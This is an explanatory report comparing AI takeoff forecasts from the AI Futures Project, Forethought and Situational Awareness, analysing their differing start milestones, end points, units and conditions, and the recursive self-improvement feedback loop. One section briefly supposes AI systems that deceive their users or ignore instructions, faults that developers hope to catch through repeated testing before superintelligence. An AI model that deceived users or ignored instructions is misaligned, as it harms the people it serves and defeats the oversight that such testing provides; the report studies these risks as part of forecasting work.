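# Comparing AI takeoff forecasts that use different milestones and units of progress

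## What takeoff forecasts measure and why they are hard to compare

AI takeoff is the period between AI that automates much or all of AI research and AI far beyond human ability. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to outperform people at every intellectual task could also design better machines, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". Scientists speculated about this for decades, and in the last few years several groups have made numerical forecasts of it.

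Three well-known forecasts each refer to a period of about a year. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, a research supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, put the median time from a "superhuman coder" to artificial superintelligence at about one year. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gives a probability of roughly 60% that automated research will compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), that automated researchers could make a decade of algorithmic progress, which he equates with five or more orders of magnitude (factors of ten), in a year or less.

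The three forecasts estimate different quantities. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long AI would take to reach a fixed milestone, and their median is one year. Forethought and Aschenbrenner estimate how much progress would happen within a year, but Forethought counts progress from all sources, while Aschenbrenner's decade covers only algorithms. The claims also differ in strength. Aschenbrenner alternates between "could" and "probably", Forethought gives a probability, and Kokotajlo and Lifland's median comes from a very wide distribution. Given a superhuman coder in March 2027, their 80% interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100.

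### What AI research consists of

An AI researcher reads the literature, thinks of a question, codes an experiment that might answer it, interprets the result and starts again. Kokotajlo and Lifland divide this work into two kinds. Experiment selection covers having ideas, ranking them and interpreting the results. People in the field often call skill at this "research taste". Experiment implementation covers coding, running and monitoring the experiments.

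Their sketch of an ordinary month at a large developer shows roughly how the two fit together. One big training run for the next model uses most of the company's chips, and several teams share the rest. Each team trains a small model about once a week and does tiny runs in between to catch bugs. Ideas that work at tiny scale get a small trial, the better ones get a larger trial, and a few end up in the big run.

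Writing the code for experiments looks easier to automate than choosing which ones to run, because a program can check whether code works, while judging whether an experiment was worth running takes longer and depends more on opinion. But Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster and overall software progress only about five times faster, since researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish and decide what to try next.

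All this work improves software, which is only one of two sources of AI progress. The other is compute (computing power), which grows when developers buy more chips or chip designers make better ones. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), "software" covers basically everything except compute, including the design of the network, the training method, the data, and the "scaffolding" of surrounding programs that lets a model use tools or work in steps. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress more narrowly, as needing less training compute to reach the same capability because of better algorithms or data.

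The tighter definition is easier to measure, but it fits some advances badly. For example, OpenAI made ChatGPT by adapting an existing model, GPT-3.5, to hold a useful conversation, and nobody has a good way to measure how much progress that was. Forethought's forecast assumes that half of recent progress came from compute and half from software. A different split would give different results from the same equations.

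Takeoff forecasters focus on software because it can improve faster than hardware. A developer can use a better algorithm in the next training run almost immediately, while a better chip has to be manufactured in quantity first. So forecasters usually imagine that the supply of chips stays fixed and only the software improves.

### The feedback loop

If AI systems take over AI research, a better system is also a better researcher, so progress in software adds to the research labour that produces further progress. This labour can grow quickly because a company can run many copies of an AI system in parallel. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026) notes that only thousands of people do frontier AI research today, and that automation could add the equivalent of millions more. But research tends to get harder, because people find the easy improvements first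 and each later one takes more effort.

Modellers express the balance between these forces as a single number, r. Roughly, when the total research effort ever spent on AI software doubles, the software doubles r times. In Forethought's model each doubling of software takes

2^(p(1/r − 1))

times as long as the doubling before it. Here p is a number between zero and one, and it is low when extra researchers working in parallel add little. If r is above 1 the exponent is negative, each doubling comes sooner than the last, and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, progress slows down again after the first boost from automation.

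Small differences in r matter a good deal. If p is 0.5, for illustration, each doubling takes about 6% less time than the one before when r is 1.2, and about 9% more when r is 0.8. Over twenty doublings at constant r, the doubling time would shrink to about a third of its starting value in the first case and grow to more than five times that value in the second (author's arithmetic). In Forethought's model, however, r falls as software nears the limit of what is possible, so even an explosion that accelerates at first eventually slows.

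Forethought puts r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. Kokotajlo and Lifland's implied value is 4. They attribute the gap mostly to how software progress is measured. It can be measured by how much less compute today's algorithms need to match a 2015 system, or by how much more compute 2015 algorithms would need to match a system of today. The second figure may be far larger, perhaps infinite, if old methods could never have reached some modern abilities with any amount of compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland compare this to chess, where Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years and still lose to the best engines. Tom Davidson, Forethought's lead modeller, doubles his estimate of r to allow for such gains, but Kokotajlo and Lifland think doubling is too little. Neither side can settle the point by measurement, because nobody can run the old algorithms at the scale the test would require.

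The available direct evidence comes from research by humans. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner roughly estimates that algorithms became about 100 times more efficient in four years while research effort at a leading laboratory grew perhaps tenfold, which suggests that r is well above 1. But laboratories' computing power also grew over those years, and some of the efficiency gain came from the extra experiments this allowed. A takeoff on a fixed supply of chips would not have that source of progress.

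*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, collects arguments from sceptics who doubt that the loop will run away at all. Ramez Naam points to OpenAI data in which AI automates only short pieces of the research process, and saw no acceleration in overall progress as of September 2026. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas fitted an economic model and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

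Newer evidence on Naam's second point comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which had four researchers spend 11 weeks inside the AI company Anthropic. In November 2026 they concluded that progress there, as measured by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check the figure, and METR itself would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Even a confirmed doubling would not settle the value of r, because it would show that AI has sped up research but not whether research would keep speeding up once compute stops growing.

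### The four parts of a forecast

Every takeoff forecast has a start, an end, a unit for what lies between them, and conditions under which its author means it to hold. For the three forecasts above they look like this:

| Forecast | Start | End | Unit | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | AI that outdoes the best human coder, much faster and in many copies | AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task | Calendar time | No growth in training compute; start in March 2027 |
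| Forethought | AI that replaces every researcher at an AI company | None; the forecast is an amount of progress | Years of progress at the recent overall rate | Constant compute; no pauses for safety, understanding or legal review |
| Situational Awareness | AI that can do an AI researcher's whole job, in millions of copies | "Vastly superhuman" systems | Orders of magnitude of algorithmic progress | Very large chip fleets, though experiments still compete for compute |

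Forecasters who expect the same events can report different takeoff lengths if they measure from different starting points. For example, two forecasters might agree that AI will take over coding in January 2028, take over the rest of AI research in January 2029, and become superintelligent in July 2029. One measures from the takeover of coding and forecasts a takeoff of eighteen months, while the other measures from full automation of AI research and forecasts six. If the second forecaster also replaced the end point with the orders of magnitude of progress expected in the first year, and made the forecast conditional on nobody pausing, the two forecasts would appear to have nothing in common, even though both forecasters still expected the same events. Conversely, two people can both forecast a takeoff of "a year" while expecting quite different futures.

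The starting milestone can change between forecasts, even within one team. Kokotajlo and Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, used the superhuman coder in April 2025. By December, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) had switched to an "automated coder", a weaker milestone. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) then organised its forecasts around a superhuman AI researcher and an AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks. The group's successive forecasts therefore cover different intervals. The word "automation" doesn't specify a clear starting point either. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown University's CSET, applies "AI R&D automation" to any use of AI that speeds up AI research, and such use began some time ago.

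The end points of forecasts vary at least as much. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, which is a lower bar than AI much better than all of them. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) lists other things people mean when they give a timeline, including when humans drop out of AI research and when human decisions can no longer change the outcome. The last of these depends as much on politics and security as on AI capabilities.

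Forecasts in some units are easier to check afterwards than others. People can check a forecast in months against a calendar if they agree on the milestones. Checking a forecast in orders of magnitude requires an estimate of how efficient the software has become, and checking one in "years of progress" requires choosing which past years to use as the standard. Some forecasts also use named models for comparison. Aschenbrenner likens his five orders of magnitude to the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and Forethought points out that GPT-2 to ChatGPT took three years and ChatGPT's model to o3 another three. Such comparisons are vivid, but they depend on which models companies chose to release and what they called them.

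Readers tend to forget a forecast's conditions before its other details. Holding compute constant makes a forecast slower than its author expects, since companies will probably keep adding chips. Assuming no pauses has the opposite effect. Lifland and colleagues likewise assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, and in the same post they urge companies to pause or slow down. If companies did so and superintelligence arrived later than forecast, the forecast would not have been wrong, because its condition would not have been met.

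### Why the number of testable systems matters

Calendar time may be what a legislature needs to know if it takes eighteen months to pass a law. Many people who work on AI safety have a further reason to care about takeoff, because they expect to find faults in AI systems by testing them. A developer trains a system, discovers that it deceives its users or ignores instructions, changes the training, and checks whether the next system is better. This works only if there are systems to test and each result comes early enough to affect the next one. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that by default there won't be time for "slow trial and error". The paper is about society's response to AI in general, but the worry applies directly to faults in AI systems.

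None of the three headline claims includes the number of new systems. Aschenbrenner comes closest. Big training runs currently take months, so he thinks a developer might do only one or a couple during the explosion, saving up several orders of magnitude of improvements for each. He calls this "kind of scary" because each model would be far beyond the last. Alternatively, he says, a developer could use one of the five orders of magnitude to finish a training run in days. Forethought's earlier paper similarly argues that long training runs would slow a takeoff, but better algorithms could shorten them. So a year with five orders of magnitude of progress might contain one or two large new systems or dozens with smaller gaps between them, a big difference for anyone relying on trial and correction.

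Small experiments don't remove the problem. Situational Awareness describes automated researchers running 100,000 experiments at the scale of GPT-4 in a year, but none of them would reveal a fault that appears only in more capable systems.

The count matters less on some views. Someone who thinks one serious fault in a sufficiently capable system would be beyond repair will take little comfort from ten well-tested predecessors. Someone who expects trustworthy AI systems to do most of the correcting may not mind if humans examine only a few. This second view faces a difficulty that Forethought raises about its own wider set of problems. Some of them arrive before there is an aligned superintelligence (one that reliably does what people intend) to help.

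The first question is how much the published forecasts still disagree when they use the same start, end, unit and conditions. The second is how many distinct AI systems developers could train, test and learn from between that start and end if each forecast were right. Neither question depends on takeoff being fast or slow, or on trial and correction succeeding given enough systems. Differences in definitions may explain much of the apparent disagreement or very little of it.

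## Where the forecasts start: automated coding, automated research, AGI

Most takeoff forecasts start when AI takes over either the coding or all of the research at an AI company. Others start at artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do almost any intellectual work. Each of these terms could describe AI systems built several years apart, so forecasters have written longer definitions that specify how many copies of the AI must run, how fast, on how much computing power, and which humans they are compared with. Changing these details can move the start of a forecast by months or years.

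### Automated coding

The automated coder (AC), which the AI Futures Project adopted in December 2025, is the least demanding starting point among the main forecasts. An AI is an AC if the leading AI company could replace all its human coders with it, using 5% of the company's compute, and work as fast as it would with human coders and no AI. The test uses the company as it was in December 2025, so the standard doesn't change as companies grow.

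An AC could be worse than people at some coding tasks and make up for it on others. A company with one might well keep its human coders, because the two together could be faster than either alone.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) restated the milestone as a choice. AC arrives when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This version is easier to picture but harder to check. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that no company actually faces this choice, and that either option would probably ruin it, since its competitors would still have both people and AI. There could also be a long gap between when laying off the engineers would be disastrous and when it would do no harm. Someone who was apparently one of the authors replied, conceding the weaknesses and asking for a better idea,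 since the alternatives they had considered all seemed worse. The December wording may be better because it compares two rates of work. A company could test this on a small scale by giving one project only AI coders and a similar project only human ones.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project began forecasting AC from "coding uplift", how much AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Daniel Kokotajlo estimated the uplift at about 2x and guessed that AC would correspond to about 20x. Another reader pointed out that a tool can greatly multiply a person's output and still produce nothing on its own. Ajeya Cotra makes the same point about farming on her blog Planned Obsolescence. Crop yields would probably fall by well over 90% without machines, but they would fall by 100% without people, because tractors can't run a farm. So although high uplift is decent evidence that AC is approaching,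 it doesn't reliably show that AC has arrived.

The superhuman coder (SC), the starting point of *AI 2027*, is much more demanding. Kokotajlo and Lifland require that a company could use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers. On average, each agent must finish the coding tasks involved in AI research 30 times faster than the company's top coder. Speed is measured by finished tasks, so an agent that thinks only ten times faster than a person could qualify if it wasted less effort. The agents must also match top coders with different specialities.

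Kokotajlo and Lifland projected that the leading company would have the equivalent of 10 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2027. They thought 5% of those chips could run 200,000 copies of an AI researcher, which would do as much as 50,000 agents working at 30 times the speed of the best humans. At 30 agents per person, that corresponds to a human staff of about 1,700 (this report's calculation). Since the threshold depends on what 5% of a company's compute can run, a company could cross it by buying more chips, without improving its AI.

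SC doesn't require the AI to come up with experiments or decide which ones to run. In *Timelines Forecast*, the companion supplement on when SC will arrive, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) expected the first SC to have some of this ability but left it out of the definition. They also compared the number of agents with the number of research engineers at the company, while the takeoff supplement uses all the company's researchers, so their version may be slightly easier to meet.

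### Automated research

Forethought's ASARA ("AI Systems for AI R&D Automation") covers all of AI research. Forethought defines it as AI that would let a company replace each of its researchers with 30 AI systems of the same ability, each thinking at 30 times human speed. This would multiply research labour by 900. No real system would have the same mix of strengths and weaknesses as a human staff, so Forethought also counts any AI that would speed up progress by as much.

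Kokotajlo and Lifland's superhuman AI researcher (SAR) sets a higher standard of skill because, in their April 2025 version, the AI has to do the job of the best human researcher, with the same 30-fold requirements for speed and number as SC. The company with 1,000 researchers would again get 30,000 replacements, but each would be as good as its best researcher. Forethought thinks the best researcher is worth much more than 30 average ones, so the two workforces would differ enormously in capability.

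In December 2025 the AI Futures Project kept the name SAR but dropped both 30-fold requirements. An SAR now has to match the research taste (skill at choosing and interpreting experiments) that the company would have if all its researchers were as good as the best one. It may use 1% of the company's compute to do this, and it must also qualify as an AC using the usual 5%. The compute allowance for research taste is smaller because companies currently spend less human labour on choosing experiments than on coding.

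Some forecasters don't separate coding from research taste. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) treats them as one kind of work. Its author sees the model as a forecast of the time to AC or SAR, not of the takeoff that follows. The 2032 date can therefore be used for either milestone, but not to estimate the gap between them.

### AGI

The AI Futures Project has mostly stopped using "AGI" as a precise term, though it still uses the label in its charts. In those charts, "AGI" means top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

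The project's December post gives a number for "virtually", although a commenter complained that the milestone was useless because the word was undefined. A TED-AI dropped into the present day, with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, could fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States. It would only have to be able to do any 10% of those jobs at a time, using no more than half of the country's AI-relevant compute.

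The three-month allowance makes this test easier to pass than it sounds. A system that knows nothing about a company's accounts would still pass if a large, well-funded team could get it ready within that time. The test also matches the short definition only loosely, because automating a job requires doing it only as well as the people who hold it, most of whom are not top experts. The exempt 5% could in principle include AI research. The project says its model translates research ability into general ability only very roughly.

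Even the forecasters can lose track of which milestone a date refers to. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, the host asked why the scenario has superhuman AI in 2027. Lifland first asked what the host meant by superhuman, since the answer depends on the milestone. He then recalled that 2027 had been Kokotajlo's median for AGI "or maybe superintelligence", though the median for superintelligence might have been 2030.

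### Which start point comes first

This table lists the start points roughly from least to most demanding.

| Start point | Work covered | Human standard | Quantity and speed | Compute allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC | Coding | The company's coders, without AI | Same total output | 5% of the company's |
| SC | Coding | The company's top coder | 30 agents per researcher, each finishing tasks 30 times faster | 5% of the company's |
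| SAR (December 2025) | All AI research | The whole staff, if everyone were as good as the best | Same total output | 1% for research taste, 5% for coding |
| ASARA | All AI research | Each researcher at their own level | 30 copies per researcher, each thinking 30 times faster | No limit given |
| SAR (April 2025) | All AI research | The best researcher | 30 agents per researcher, each finishing tasks 30 times faster | 5% of the company's |
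| TED-AI | 95% of US remote jobs | Top experts, in the short definition | Any 10% of the jobs at once | Half of US AI compute |

Parts of this order follow from the definitions. An SC can do everything an AC can and much more. The December SAR must be an AC. The April SAR must be able to do everything an SC can, so SC cannot come after the April SAR. ASARA has as many copies as the April SAR but less skill, so it should come earlier than the April SAR.

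ASARA's position relative to SC is much less clear. Forethought considers ASARA closer to SC than to the April SAR, even though ASARA automates all of research and SC only the coding. But SC's agents have to beat the best coder in the company, while ASARA's only have to match the average employee. Also, an ASARA agent that thinks 30 times faster may not finish its work 30 times faster, because a two-hour experiment still takes two hours. A company could therefore have ASARA without SC, or SC without ASARA if its AI wrote superb code but couldn't identify which experiments were worth running.

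How close an SC is to an ASARA in practice depends on the first SC's research taste. Lifland and Jurkovic expected its taste to be at least as good as that of the median researcher at a leading company. Kokotajlo and Lifland, writing in the same month, put it at the 25th percentile. An SC with median taste would already be more or less an ASARA, while one at the 25th percentile would still fall somewhat short.

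Kokotajlo and Lifland's figures put ASARA closer to the SAR than to SC. They estimate that giving each researcher 30 copies that work 30 times as fast would make software progress about 21 times faster, compared with 5 times for SC and 25 times for the April SAR. Forethought's median estimate for the same workforce is 8 times. Its claim that ASARA resembles SC is therefore reasonable if we accept its estimate of the extra labour's effect, but doubtful if we accept Kokotajlo and Lifland's.

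In Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation, the median time between SC and the April SAR is 0.3 years, and the 90th percentile is just under one year. If ASARA falls between the two, treating it as SC would usually misplace the start by less than four months (author's arithmetic).

They forecast this short gap partly because they give a 15% chance that the first SC will already be a SAR, since people are bad at guessing which skills will be hard for machines. They give a 55% chance that the AI will only lack training in research skills, in which case developers might have it practise on tasks such as predicting an experiment's result before the experiment is run. They give the remaining 30% to a scientific problem that must be solved first, such as the lack of a reliable way to score research ideas during training.

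Some early evidence from 2026 favours a short gap. In the AI Futures Project's August update, Brendan Halstead mentions preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste. However, the testers could verify the answers to these tasks, and research taste matters most where there is no verifiable answer yet.

ASARA's place relative to the December SAR is uncertain for another reason, which is that ASARA has more labour while the SAR has better labour. If the best researcher is worth 30 average ones, a staff of only the best does 30 times the work of an average staff, far short of ASARA's 900 times. For the two to be equal, the best researcher would have to be worth 900 average ones (author's arithmetic), and Forethought says only that the figure is "much more than 30".

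### How much automation is "full" automation

Forethought chose the figure of 900 more or less arbitrarily. Full automation of AI research could mean replacing each researcher with one slightly better AI system, or with a million vastly better ones. Forethought considers definitions that range from 10 to 100,000 times the current research labour, and expects AI to pass through the whole range as it improves. On a logarithmic scale, 900 is almost exactly in the middle of that range (author's arithmetic).

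With a weak definition, such as 10 times the labour, the takeoff is measured from an early point and looks slow at first. It might accelerate over several years before becoming very fast. Forethought avoids this starting point partly because its model holds compute constant, and over several years growing compute would make the acceleration much quicker than the model predicts. A company could meet a strong definition only after a lot of rapid progress in software. Much of the takeoff would then come before the starting point, and the forecast would make the rest look short.

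Forethought's other assumptions allow a rough estimate of how much the choice of definition matters. In its model, research labour rises in step with the quality of AI software, which has recently doubled about every three months. Just after ASARA, at the median speed-up, a doubling would take about 11 days. Going from 900 to 100,000 times the labour takes nearly seven doublings, so measuring the takeoff from the strong definition would shorten it by about two and a half months. Measuring from the weak definition would add six and a half doublings, which would take between two and a half months at the post-ASARA pace and 19 months at the recent pace (author's arithmetic). The choice of definition alone could therefore change a published takeoff length by more than a year.

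Forethought also ran a version of its model in which AI improves gradually from today's systems to ASARA, so it didn't have to choose a single starting point. This version is probably closer to what would happen. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examines an Anthropic risk report, criticises the company's argument for missing the possibility that AI research speeds up substantially before it is fully automated. Any forecast that starts at full automation also leaves out this period, although many of the changes people care about may begin during it.

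Cotra defines three levels of research automation by how research would go without people. AI is "adequate" once it could make any progress without them, however slowly. It reaches "parity" when losing the AI would slow research more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when research would go faster without people. She earlier defined full automation as the point where progress would slow by less than 25% if the leading company fired its technical staff, and she places that point slightly beyond parity. In these terms, AC is roughly parity for coding alone.

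Cotra guesses that parity will come a couple of years after adequacy, and supremacy within another year. Any of the three could be called "automated AI research" in casual conversation, so the phrase covers about three years of her forecast (author's arithmetic). She notes that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, the choice of definition can easily double or triple the median forecast.

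The word "takeoff" can have the same problem. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the end of 2028 as Kokotajlo's median for "AI takeoff". The post uses the term for the full automation of AI research, so takeoff there is a date rather than a period.

### What the 2025 redefinitions changed

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced superhuman coder (SC) with automated coder (AC) as its main coding milestone, so its takeoff forecasts started from an earlier milestone. A duration measured from AC includes the time from AC to SC, which the April forecast left out.

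Nobody has measured this extra time, but two sets of forecasts give a rough idea of it. *Timelines Forecast* separately estimates how long it would take to get from an AI coder that works at human speed and cost to one that meets the 30-fold requirements. At the 2024 rate of progress, Lifland's median was about seven months and Jurkovic's six, while FutureSearch's professional forecasters said about thirteen and a half. The AI Futures Project's December model gives a similar estimate. With Lifland's settings, its median for automated coding was late 2030, and with every parameter at its median, it reached SC in December 2031. The two dates come from different calculations, so the gap of about a year is only approximate (author's arithmetic). The gap would also shrink if AI were already speeding up research considerably.

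This makes it easy to misread how Kokotajlo's views have changed. In April 2025, his and Lifland's median takeoff was about one year. A year later, Lifland mentioned in a discussion on the AI Futures Project's blog that the new model also gave one year with Kokotajlo's settings. The first forecast starts from SC and the second from AC, so the later one fits more progress into the same time, although the new model, unlike the old one, also lets compute grow.

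Without the 30-fold requirements, an AI can qualify as a SAR earlier. This shortens the time from automated coding to SAR and lengthens the time from SAR to superintelligence, even if nothing about the expected future has changed. The difference between the 2025 and 2026 figures for "SAR to superintelligence" therefore partly reflects the new definition.

The project avoided these problems in its own comparison by measuring takeoff from SC in both models. With Lifland's settings, the new model predicted a slower median takeoff than the old one, but still gave a 38% chance of a takeoff at least as fast as the old median. Comparing the new AC figures with the old SC figures would have exaggerated this difference.

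### The 2026 claims of automation

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern". The term covers AI that completes clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The target dated from the previous autumn, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted intern-level AI by September 2026 and more advanced AI researchers by March 2028, as The Information reported at the time.

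The intern doesn't meet any of the definitions above. An AC has to keep a company's coding going without human coders, but the intern is defined as working under human direction. The definition also doesn't specify how many interns OpenAI can run, how fast they are or how much compute they need. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, people decide what to do and agents take on bounded pieces of the work. The article also cautions that the announcement's figure of 3.1 workdays reflects how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

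The March 2028 target is harder to match to a milestone. OpenAI describes an automated AI researcher that can "work under human supervision" to advance deep learning and alignment. If it could do an average researcher's job, and OpenAI could run 30 fast copies for each employee, it would amount to ASARA. But a slow and expensive system that did one researcher's job under close supervision would also fit the description, and would hardly count as the start of a takeoff. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog noted that the project's mid-2028 median for AC lined up well with OpenAI's date, but AC is about replacing coders, while OpenAI's target is an AI researcher.

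Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude led this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much Claude had led. The measure also differs in kind from all the start points, because it gives a share of current work, while ASARA and the April SAR depend on how much total research labour the AI could supply. Even if the share reached 100%, a human could still supervise every project, and the company might have twice its former research labour or a thousand times as much.

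Current systems come closest to a start point in coding. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude produces so much code at Anthropic that human review has become the bottleneck. AC could have arrived even though the company still needs people to check the code, because AC only requires that AI coders alone do as well as human coders alone, and both could do worse than the present mixture. Anthropic's published share of AI-written code doesn't show whether the company would get as much done with unreviewed AI code as it once did with people and no AI.

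Public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development either, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges. It reports that on CORE-Bench, a test of whether AI can reproduce the results of published research, systems went from about 20% success in 2024 to saturating the test fifteen months later.

The best outside judgements are that none of the start points has been reached. Cotra thinks that if AI agents had to do all of AI research without people, they would probably get stuck and progress would stop within weeks, though she wouldn't be totally shocked to be wrong. Kokotajlo estimated a coding uplift of 2, far below the 20 he associates with AC. In the same August update, the AI Futures Project judged that events were moving 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, and calculated that at 75% of the scenario's pace, AC would arrive in mid-2027.

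## Where the forecasts end: what counts as superintelligence

Forecasters define the starting points by comparing AI with real people, such as a company's coders or its best researcher. No living person matches the end points, so forecasters have to decide how far above humans to set them, and on what scale. Some specify a distance above the best humans, some offer only an analogy, and Forethought doesn't name a level of ability.

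### The main definitions

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at almost everything, from creative work in science to dealing with people. It could be one computer, a network of them or even brain tissue grown in a laboratory, and it need not be conscious. Bostrom didn't specify how much smarter it must be. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things that no individual can, they are worse than one person at many others, such as holding a conversation in real time.

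*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), requires an artificial superintelligence (ASI) to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and to do so at least ten times faster. The hypothetical experts have only 2010 technology, because otherwise they might build an ASI to solve the problem. A group of 20,000 would put in 200,000 person-years of work, which an ASI would have to outdo in about one year (author's arithmetic).

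An AI company might pass this test more through the number of its AIs than through their individual ability, since Genewein and colleagues allow a single ASI to consist of millions of copies. The AI workforce that Kokotajlo and Lifland projected for 2027, equivalent to 50,000 of the best researchers working 30 times faster, would do 1.5 million researcher-years every year (author's arithmetic). Such a workforce might beat any human group at AI research even if no single agent in it were smarter than the best person. To count as an ASI, it would also have to beat any human group in nearly every other field.

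In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner suggests that "vastly superhuman" AI would be as far beyond expert researchers as a smart high-schooler is beyond a preschooler. He expects five or more orders of magnitude (OOMs) of algorithmic progress to take AI from expert level to that level. But if software became 100,000 times more efficient and the resulting AI were only somewhat better than top experts, the OOMs he forecast would have arrived without producing superintelligence.

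Kokotajlo and Lifland tried to specify how far above humans a superintelligence must be. Their superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) only has to be superhuman at AI research. Its lead over the company's best researcher must be twice that researcher's lead over the company's median researcher. Their artificial superintelligence (ASI) must meet the same condition at every cognitive task, compared with the best and median professionals in the whole field.

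In December 2025 the AI Futures Project kept the doubled gap but no longer required a SIAR to be 30 times faster and more numerous than human researchers. It also changed "every cognitive task" to "virtually all". An ASI now has to pass the same test as a TED-AI, automating 95% of US remote jobs after three months of preparation, but it must do so at the doubled-gap standard.

The change to "virtually all" removes a logical problem. Taken literally, the April 2025 wording rules out every possible AI, because none could be far better than the best human at a game people already play perfectly. Eliezer Yudkowsky points out in *Superintelligent*, a 2016 reference entry he edited with others, that a superintelligence couldn't beat a person at tic-tac-toe if both played perfectly. His definition therefore requires AI to be either much better than all humans or as good as possible.

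| End point | Scope | Human standard | Required lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIAR (April 2025) | AI research | The company's best researcher | Twice the gap from median to best, in log skill; also 30 times the speed and number |
| SIAR (December 2025) | AI research | The company's best researcher | Twice the gap, in standard deviations |
| ASI (April 2025) | Every cognitive task | The best professional in each field | Twice the gap |
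| ASI (December 2025) | 95% of US remote jobs | The best human at each job | Twice the gap, from a standardised median |
| Bostrom | Practically every field | The best human brains | "Much smarter" |
| Genewein and colleagues | Virtually all tasks | Tens of thousands of experts over ten years | Reliably better, and ten times faster |
| Situational Awareness | AI research, then everything | Expert AI researchers | A jump like preschooler to high-schooler |

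### What "twice the gap" means

In April 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland measured the gap on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step multiplies skill by the same amount. If the best researcher is three times as good as the median, a SIAR is nine times as good as the best. To estimate the actual gap between the median and the best, they asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone were as good as the company's best employee instead of its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, or 3.25 times counting only research taste. They used the lower figure for AI beyond the human range, which makes a SIAR about ten times as good as the best researcher.

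A second wording of their definition puts a SIAR "2 doublings more" above the best researcher than the best is above the median. If the best researcher is 3.25 times as good as the median, a SIAR would be 13 times as good as the best. The two wordings agree only if the best researcher is exactly four times as good as the median (author's arithmetic).

The December version uses standard deviations, a measure of spread. On a bell curve, about one person in six is more than one standard deviation above the middle, and about one in 740 is more than three. To place an AI on this scale, the AI Futures Project imagines drawing an unlimited number of researchers from the process that produced the company's real ones, for example by visiting parallel Earths. It asks what share of them the AI would surpass and converts this into standard deviations, s. A SIAR then satisfies

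s(SIAR) − s(top) = 2 × [s(top) − s(median)].

A SIAR is three times as far above the median researcher as the top researcher is. In a company with 1,000 researchers, the top one is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, which puts a SIAR at about 9.3. Only about one researcher in 10^20 would be this good, so we would expect to search 10^17 companies of this size to find one researcher this good (author's arithmetic).

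Tom Davidson arrives at a much lower bar in a footnote to Forethought's paper because he measures the gap in rank by powers of ten. He assumes that the median technical employee at a leading AI company is about the 1,000th best in the world, three powers of ten below the best. Doubling that gap puts a SIAR six powers of ten, or a million-fold, beyond the top expert. We would expect to find someone that good among a million Earths, so the December definition is about 100 billion times more selective (author's arithmetic).

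How talent is distributed determines which count is closer to the April definition. If skill is lognormal (its logarithm follows a bell curve), each extra standard deviation multiplies skill by the same amount. The April and December definitions then describe the same AI, about ten times as good as the best researcher, and a person that skilled would be one in 10^20. If skill instead follows a power law, which makes extreme talent more common, each tenfold step in rank multiplies skill by the same amount. Davidson's count then roughly matches the April definition, and the December SIAR would be roughly 1,000 times as good as the best researcher (author's arithmetic).

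Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed a lognormal distribution in their calculations. But they also guessed that a thousand or a million Earths would contain someone with about ten times the research taste of today's best, and said this loosely corresponded to a SIAR. Their guess fits Davidson's million far better than 10^17. Data from real researchers can't settle the matter, because a group of 1,000 people reveals very little about the distribution beyond three standard deviations.

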